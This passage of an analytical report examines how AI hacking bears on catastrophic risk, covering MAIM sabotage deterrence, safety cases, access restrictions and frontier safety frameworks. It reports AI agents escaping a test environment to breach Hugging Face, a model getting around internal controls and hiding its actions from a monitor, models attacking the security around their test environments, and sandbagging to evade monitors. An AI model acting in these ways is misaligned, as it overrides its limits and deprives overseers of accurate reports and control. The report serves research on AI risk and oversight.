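States could also use hacking to delay dangerous AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. If one country came close to building a superintelligence alone, its rivals would fear for their survival, because the country might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate them. The rivals would therefore threaten to disable the project, and no country would dare to race ahead.

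The threat works as a ladder, on which each step is more aggressive than the one before:

1. Spies learn what the rival project is doing by reading its messages or hacking its employees' phones.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with the training data, the weights or the chips, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it.
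4. The armed forces bomb the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that the lower steps would usually be enough. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which would help to disguise sabotage. A country would also struggle to protect its project. Putting a data centre underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues think the resulting stalemate could postpone superintelligence and prevent many cases of loss of control.

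They don't expect the stalemate to be stable without help. They want states to agree on what each step of the ladder means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

Delaney breaks their argument into three claims and estimates a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

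| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the US builds superintelligence | About 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The US backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25% that all three are true. Delaney describes this as the chance that deterrence slows AI development by at least six months. But his second claim already includes a six-month delay, so by his numbers the chance of such a delay is 42%, whether or not the United States then backs down. The 25% is better described as the chance of a delay that ends with the United States backing down.

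One of Delaney's main doubts is that it isn't obvious when to attack. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, while an AI project grows gradually, so its owner could expand it in small steps that never justify sabotage. He also gives the reply that a vague threat can still deter, and that minor attacks could show where the limit is. Another doubt is that China might fear American retaliation too much to act. If it did act, the United States might respond with force, so sabotage meant to prevent a catastrophe could cause a different one.

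Hacking makes this kind of deterrence less dangerous. Without hacking, a state that wanted to stop a rival's project would have to rely on insiders, bomb a data centre or do nothing. But sabotage by hacking works only if AI companies remain vulnerable to foreign states, and the same vulnerability lets those states steal model weights. Delaney therefore lists avoiding RAND's highest security level as something that supporters of MAIM might recommend. This would mean accepting a higher risk of theft in exchange for a possible delay.

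That delay would reduce the total risk only if people used the time well and the sabotage did not start a war. Suppose a successful stalemate would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by four percentage points, a figure invented for illustration. If the attempt had a 25% chance of succeeding, the average benefit would be one point, and it would be outweighed if the attempt raised the risk of an equally bad nuclear war by more than one point. Even a small risk of escalation therefore matters when deterrence is more likely to fail than to succeed.

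### Incidents as warnings

An AI's hacking may alarm people into slowing down. In 2026, concern about AI hacking delayed models even before the attack on Hugging Face. In April, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. In June, the Trump administration restricted access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version of Mythos modified to be worse at hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. Saxe says the administration also delayed GPT-5.6.

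Incidents inside OpenAI then directly affected its work. On 20 July, the company disclosed that it had temporarily paused access to a model it was using internally, because the model had got around internal controls and, separately, disguised its actions from a monitor. The next day, it took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* quotes the company's announcement of strict new controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity".

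OpenAI said the controls would apply while it repaired the vulnerabilities, so it presented the slowdown as temporary, not as a decision to develop AI more slowly. Such a delay may prevent a repeat of the accident, but it leaves the developer's long-term plans unchanged.

The attack also led to demands for broader action. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory testing and oversight to replace voluntary measures. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, warned that the next incident might do more damage unless the whole industry took precautions. The administration's stated position was that it didn't want to burden companies with rules or fall behind China.

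Saxe would welcome a worldwide pause for safety research but doubts that American and Chinese companies could agree on one. He expects companies to fix some of the problem because customers don't want a programming assistant that occasionally hacks another business. He thinks regulation will be needed for the dangers that don't affect sales.

Warnings also tend to make people guard against what they have just seen. After a break-in, a company is likely to isolate its test environments better. That does little to stop a company from giving an AI too much authority, or an AI from helping someone start an epidemic. Even agents in test environments continued to cause trouble, as in the October 2026 attack on Epoch AI's website. That attack happened at a different organisation, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's repairs failed.

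If AI systems could never hack, people might get fewer warnings about misaligned AI. The July agents' hacking showed how far they would go for a test score, and another company could detect it. Agents with the same tendencies but no ability to hack might have cheated in less visible ways, and their developer might have given them more authority.

### The balance between attack and defence

AI can also delay a catastrophe by finding software flaws so that people can fix them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that about 50 experts at a July 2025 meeting broadly agreed that AI had not yet changed the basic balance between attackers and defenders. Attackers were still making plenty of money with stolen passwords, fake messages and known flaws, so they had little reason to change their methods.

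A year later, Saxe thought AI had helped defenders more than attackers. He says defenders had used AI to fix tens of thousands of flaws. He also says Google had found and fixed thousands, he thinks in its Chrome browser, apparently before attackers could use them. Software companies have an advantage because they can search a program for flaws before releasing it. AI could also watch for intruders across networks too large for human staff to monitor. Saxe gives his view as an impression, not a measurement, and he has a commercial interest in it because he co-founded a security company.

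Hugging Face's response to the July attack supports part of his argument. AI helped its staff do in hours an analysis that would usually take days. But the commercial models they tried first refused to examine the attackers' commands, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff switched to GLM-5.2. Safeguards that stop people from using AI in attacks can therefore also slow defenders.

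Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study the governance of AI, have proposed a model in which growing investment on both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and each side has the same independent probability *p* of finding any particular one. The defender repairs a share *s* of the flaws it finds. An attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender hasn't repaired it, so the expected number of usable flaws is

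100 × p × (1 − s × p).

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | If they repair 80% | If they repair half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 | 50 |

When the attacker and defender both search very little, they rarely find the same flaw, so the defender's repairs remove almost none of the flaws the attacker has found. When both search thoroughly, the defender has already found nearly everything the attacker finds. If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the danger is greatest at a moderate level of searching and almost disappears as searching becomes thorough. If it repairs only half, the danger never falls, because better searching keeps giving the attacker unrepaired flaws.

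Even in the most favourable column, defenders aren't completely safe. With an average of one usable flaw, there is still a 63% chance that the attacker has at least one, and one may be enough. The model also leaves out new software, which would bring new flaws and could restart the process.

Lohn reviewed nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, many of which don't depend on how many flaws each side finds. Defenders design their own networks, can monitor them, and can make an attacker get through several barriers. Attackers choose the target and the moment, need only one success, don't have to keep anyone's services running, and tend to have less bureaucracy. Lohn considered how different levels of AI progress would affect each argument and concluded that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave some unchanged. He found no single answer to which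 side would benefit overall, and he describes his assessments as preliminary.

The danger from software flaws may therefore be temporary in some places and lasting in others. A browser that updates itself every few weeks could become much harder to attack. A water plant may run software for years or decades without a fix, because the plant can't shut down, the supplier has closed, or other equipment needs the old version. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "patch lag". They describe an attack that would switch large numbers of digital thermostats on and off until the power surges burned out transformers. The danger could therefore last longest in some of the places where hacking could do the most physical harm.

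Attackers may also turn to weaknesses that better software can't remove. Participants in the 2025 meeting expected them to rely more on deceiving people as AI helped defenders repair code. According to Newsit, the US National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies seriously threatened encryption, although American officials said the danger was neither immediate nor general. If someone broke a widely used method of encryption, every organisation that relied on it would have to replace it, and spies could read messages they had already stored.

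While attackers have a temporary advantage, the order in which people get access to AI matters. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of organisations so they could strengthen their defences before others had similar tools. Stealing the model would shorten that head start. But holding a model back for too long deprives most defenders of it, which is why Saxe thinks the US government should have allowed Mythos and GPT-5.6 to be released sooner. Regional hospitals, where one or two people may handle all the computer security, would probably need help as well as access.

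### The net effect on timing

Hacking by AI systems probably brings catastrophe closer on balance, because it gives an AI a faster way to gather resources. It could delay catastrophe mainly by serving as a warning, but that depends on people making lasting changes beyond fixing the immediate problem. An AI's ability to find software flaws has a more balanced effect, because it helps people repair software as well as attack it.

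It is less clear whether hacking by people would bring catastrophe sooner or delay it. Theft spreads dangerous models and know-how, but other leaks and open-weight models may spread them only months later anyway. Sabotage could delay catastrophe by more than theft hastens it, but there is no record of states using it to hold back superintelligence, and an attempt could end in war. The evidence isn't strong enough to estimate any of these effects in years.

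## What tests of hacking ability and safety thresholds can show

Developers test how well their AI models can hack, and a poor result makes a model easier to release. But a model that can't hack may still be able to cause a catastrophe, because biological misuse and delegated force appear to be routes that don't require hacking. Inability to hack would rule out catastrophe only if every route open to the model required it.

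A particular AI system may still need to hack to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a company keeps an AI on an isolated computer, guards its weights well, and lets it do nothing except label photographs of galaxies. The AI controls no equipment and can't hold a conversation, so breaking out might be its only way to do harm, and a reliable finding that it can't hack would be reassuring. The same finding would be much less reassuring if the company put the model in charge of a power station. Inferring that a model can't cause a catastrophe because it can't hack requires knowing how people use it as well as what it can do, so no test of the model alone can justify that inference.

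A failed hacking test can also be reassuring because a model that hacks badly may be weak in other ways too. In that case, hacking ability is a sign of danger even if the danger comes from the model's other abilities.

### The safety case for a model that can't hack

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. One kind of safety case for AI is the "inability argument." In the general form that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches, the developer claims that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The developer then lists red lines, such as particular dangerous abilities, and gives evidence that the model doesn't cross them.

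Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for hacking. They start from the claim that releasing a model creates no unacceptable cyber risk, and divide it until each part is narrow enough to test:

1. The developer separates familiar kinds of attack from novel ones.
2. For familiar attacks, it lists "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
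3. It chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack. These are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system.
4. It sets a limit. The model must not help the non-expert perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice".
5. It runs the tests and argues that they brought out the model's full ability.

Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer relies on watching for them after release. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

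| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has chosen the right risk models | Work by outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring; a plan for taking the model offline | Harm comes too fast; the developer is reluctant to withdraw a product |
| The tasks and limits match real attacks | Experiments with people of different skill; expert opinion | The developer picks tasks its model does badly on |
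| The tests brought out the model's full ability | Extra tools and training; independent review | State hackers have better training data; the model underperforms on purpose |

The argument holds only if all four of these claims are true. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true would be about 66%. If one were false, the model might still be safe, but the argument would no longer show that it is. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later versions assign probabilities.

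Even a flawless cyber safety case would cover only part of the danger. Developers need separate safety cases for biological weapons and loss of control, and they must also argue that they have identified all the major kinds of risk. Goemans and colleagues' template covers none of this. A successful cyber case therefore provides no evidence about whether a model could help someone start an epidemic, or could itself misuse an army that a government had put under its control.

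The template also leaves out much of the hacking in stories of AI takeover, because it assumes the attackers are people and tests how much the model helps them. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered attacks by AI systems acting on their own to be speculative and left them for later research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did act on their own, so a developer would now need to extend the template to cover such attacks, as well as routes to catastrophe that don't involve hacking.

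Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest harmful tasks, because a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This inference is reasonable when both tasks involve hacking, but it doesn't extend to other abilities. A model that can't exploit the simplest software flaw might still be very persuasive.

### Hacking as a sign of other abilities

If the ability to hack is only a sign of danger, the usefulness of a hacking test depends on how often dangerous and harmless models pass it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten could take over the world by some route. Of these, 95% pass the test, while only 20% of the harmless models do. A model that passes then has a 35% chance of being dangerous, and one that fails has a chance of less than 1%. In this example, a failed test is reassuring even if none of the dangerous models would need to hack to take over.

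The reassurance is fragile, though.

| What happens before the test | Chance that a model that fails is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Every model does its best | 0.7% |
| Half of the dangerous models that could pass fail on purpose | 6.8% |
| Developers remove hacking skill from every model and change nothing else | 10% |

In the last row, every model fails, so the test no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. Removing hacking ability may still prevent harm that requires hacking, but it also means that failing the test is no longer evidence that a model lacks other abilities.

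Deliberate underperformance, as in the second row, is called sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model, could underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This is evidence that the model can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted. Goemans and colleagues suggest training a model on examples of successful attacks to bring out hidden skill, but this may fail if the examples are poor.

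Some evidence suggests that hacking has improved along with more general skills. In late 2025, the security testing company Irregular saw growing evidence of progress in several hacking skills, including working out how a program functions and combining several flaws in one attack. Only 18 months earlier, the company said in Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills*, models had struggled with "basic logic" and been poor at programming. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that Astra had made significant advances in both programming and cybersecurity.

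This evidence is weaker than it looks because AI models have improved at many things since 2024, so almost any two of their skills would appear to rise together. A better study would compare models released at about the same time and check whether those best at programming were also best at hacking. An even stronger study would train two otherwise similar models, one with material about hacking and one without, and compare their other abilities.

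Hacking ability is a better sign of some dangers than others. An AI that plans its own takeover probably needs strong programming and reasoning, which would also help it hack, but an AI that gives biological advice may need neither. Gradual disempowerment requires only that AI systems do jobs well enough for employers to prefer them to people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI was more persuasive than people mainly because it wrote more, which has little to do with finding software flaws. For the last three dangers, a model's failure on a hacking test would be poor evidence of safety even if the test measured its full ability.

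In any case, the most capable models no longer fail these tests. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) stated that the company had so far been confident its models were safe to release because of the models' limitations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

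OpenAI can't cite an inability to hack as the reason a model like this is safe. Goemans and colleagues name two other arguments for safety. A "control" argument is that safeguards prevent the model from doing harm, and a "trustworthiness" argument is that the model would behave well even if it could do harm.

### Removing a skill or restricting access to it

A developer could try to remove a model's hacking skill, or keep it and limit who can use it. Removal is difficult because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. To repair a security flaw, a model has to recognise it and understand what an intruder could do with it. Anthropic's publicly available models still review code and look for flaws in programs whose source code the user owns, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). A model that knew nothing about flaws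 would be worse at this work, though it isn't clear how much its other skills would suffer.

Removing narrower knowledge, such as examples of working attacks, might do less damage. But anyone with an open-weight model can train it further and may be able to restore what its developer removed. Researchers are still looking for ways to make such removal last.

Anthropic and OpenAI have mainly restricted access instead. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for different levels of access and gives those it approves a version with fewer automatic blocks. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten challenges that required an attack in several stages, with five attempts at each.

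| Level of access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access, for work such as analysing malicious software | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access, for authorised practice attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6% success rate without any safeguards, almost the same as with Red Team Access. This shows that the model still has the skill. The safeguards keep ordinary users from reaching it, but someone who stole the weights could run the model without those safeguards.

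Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models seem to follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as a generally available model with safeguards that "block most cyber work", and offers Mythos 5.1 to approved security teams. Fable 5.1 would hardly need those safeguards if it couldn't hack, although the Hindustan Times described Fable 5 as a version of Mythos modified to be worse at hacking, which sounds as if the ability was removed.

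OpenAI likewise planned to give Astra's advanced hacking features first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also has other protections, including systems that check conversations for misuse, so the real chance should be lower.

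Restricting the skill lets defenders keep using it. Organisations with early access to Mythos found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic. If Anthropic had removed the skill completely, these organisations would have had to find the flaws some other way.

### Why access limits do little about a model's own conduct

Checking who customers are helps stop people who want to use an AI for hacking, but it doesn't show whether the AI will hack without being told to. An honest security team could pass every check and still be using a misaligned model.

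A misaligned model might have more freedom with an approved user. Anthropic reserves its least restricted level of access for organisations that test systems such as power grids and telephone networks. The model would therefore face the fewest blocks where its hacking could do some of the most physical harm, although the policy makes sense if the main danger is a malicious customer. Red Team Access is safer in this respect because Anthropic still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption.

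Limits on customers also can't prevent harm before a model is released. The July attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges growing risks from developing and testing models internally. The company therefore distinguishes between malicious users and a model's own unauthorised actions, and plans safeguards against both. A model could take unauthorised actions during training as well as after release.

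The two kinds of safeguard overlap, however. A program that blocks suspicious commands can stop one whether a user or the model came up with it. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, those safeguards can restrain a model's own conduct, but only when the developer has them switched on. OpenAI had reduced or disabled several of them for the earlier test.

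Developers have since added protections that don't depend on who the user is. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's leading models without live internet access, while other strong models try to break out of the same isolated system so that staff can find its weaknesses. OpenAI also monitors models during training and use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring takes about 20% more computing power.

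Anthropic built a program that detects a model's attempts to escape from a test. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic blames its incidents on poor security, but also on the models' "motivated reasoning" and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better isolation doesn't correct either tendency.

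Some evidence suggests that training can improve a model's conduct without making it a worse hacker. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises in which they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, although Astra is the better hacker. If the result holds in real use, a hacking score does not reliably predict whether a model will hack without permission.

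But even after a result of zero in 100 tests, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, which could mean many attacks if people used the model millions of times. A model may also behave better in a test than elsewhere. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to sabotage a task. These findings make its good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

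Monitoring for unauthorised actions also does little against harm done through authorised access. If a power company has put an AI in charge of its circuit breakers, a harmful command to open them may look like normal work.

### How current rules classify hacking

Safety rules could treat hacking as a catastrophe in itself, as a means to one, or as both. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats it as both. Version 2, from April 2025, was still the basis for Astra's classification in September 2026, although OpenAI had begun to rewrite it. It defines two levels of hacking ability:

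- **High:** the model removes obstacles to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale. It might do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and use of important flaws.
- **Critical:** the model can create working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. A model also qualifies if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

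OpenAI treats hacking as a direct source of harm at both levels. At the High level, it worries about a larger volume of attacks. At the Critical level, it warns of "catastrophe from unilateral actors, hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure". It also treats hacking as a way to disable safeguards against other causes of catastrophe. A model that can act independently for long periods and get around OpenAI's restrictions could "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

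A Critical rating describes a model's skill at breaking into computers, which is only one of the steps to mass death, so it doesn't show that the model could kill ten million people by hacking. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is also much broader than Sotala's definition of catastrophe, because it starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

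OpenAI also recognises some dangers that don't involve hacking. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement in separate categories, so a low hacking score doesn't offset a high score in either. It lists autonomous replication as a subject for further research, and defines it as surviving, gathering resources and resisting shutdown in ways that cause severe harm without using any ability from the tracked categories, which include hacking. In 2025, OpenAI didn't consider this threat well enough understood to set formal thresholds for it.

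The European Union's Code of Practice treats hacking and loss of control as separate risks. Chin lists the Code's four systemic risks as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI wrote a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the Code and a California law. The framework defines cyber offence as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", and its highest level for this risk repeats the Critical definition almost word for word.

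For loss of control, the same document uses the Code's broad definition and includes cases where a model evades its developer's controls. A model could evade them by hacking, and one example of a dangerous ability is inserting flaws into software without experts noticing. An AI that hacked its way out of a laboratory would therefore fall under both headings, while an AI that people depended on too much to shut down might fall only under loss of control. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control levels as exploratory, so its rules are least settled for some of the routes to catastrophe that don't involve hacking.

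Anthropic's rules rely less on a single ability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires reports on the risks from its models. One chapter of the August *Risk Report* (2026) combines all three kinds of argument that Goemans and colleagues distinguish. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Anthropic reports changing two thresholds, which concern the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons.

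In an argument of this kind, hacking is one of several means a misaligned model might use. This makes the argument more relevant to harm through authorised access, because a well-aligned model would not abuse its access. But Anthropic must also show that it has thought of all the important threats. Goemans and colleagues' template depends on the same claim, which is just as hard to establish here.

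The wider industry also treats hacking and independent action by AI as separate concerns. Chin notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, lists three areas of consensus: advanced cyber threats, advanced autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Rules based on what a model can do are poorly suited to detecting gradual disempowerment. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it can measure the relevant ability. Hacking is unusually easy to measure because a test can hide text in a computer system and check whether the model finds it. No similar test can measure how much authority people have given to AI systems, since that depends on the choices of companies and governments. Regulators would need information about how people use AI, such as which power stations it controls and whether the staff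 can still run them without it.
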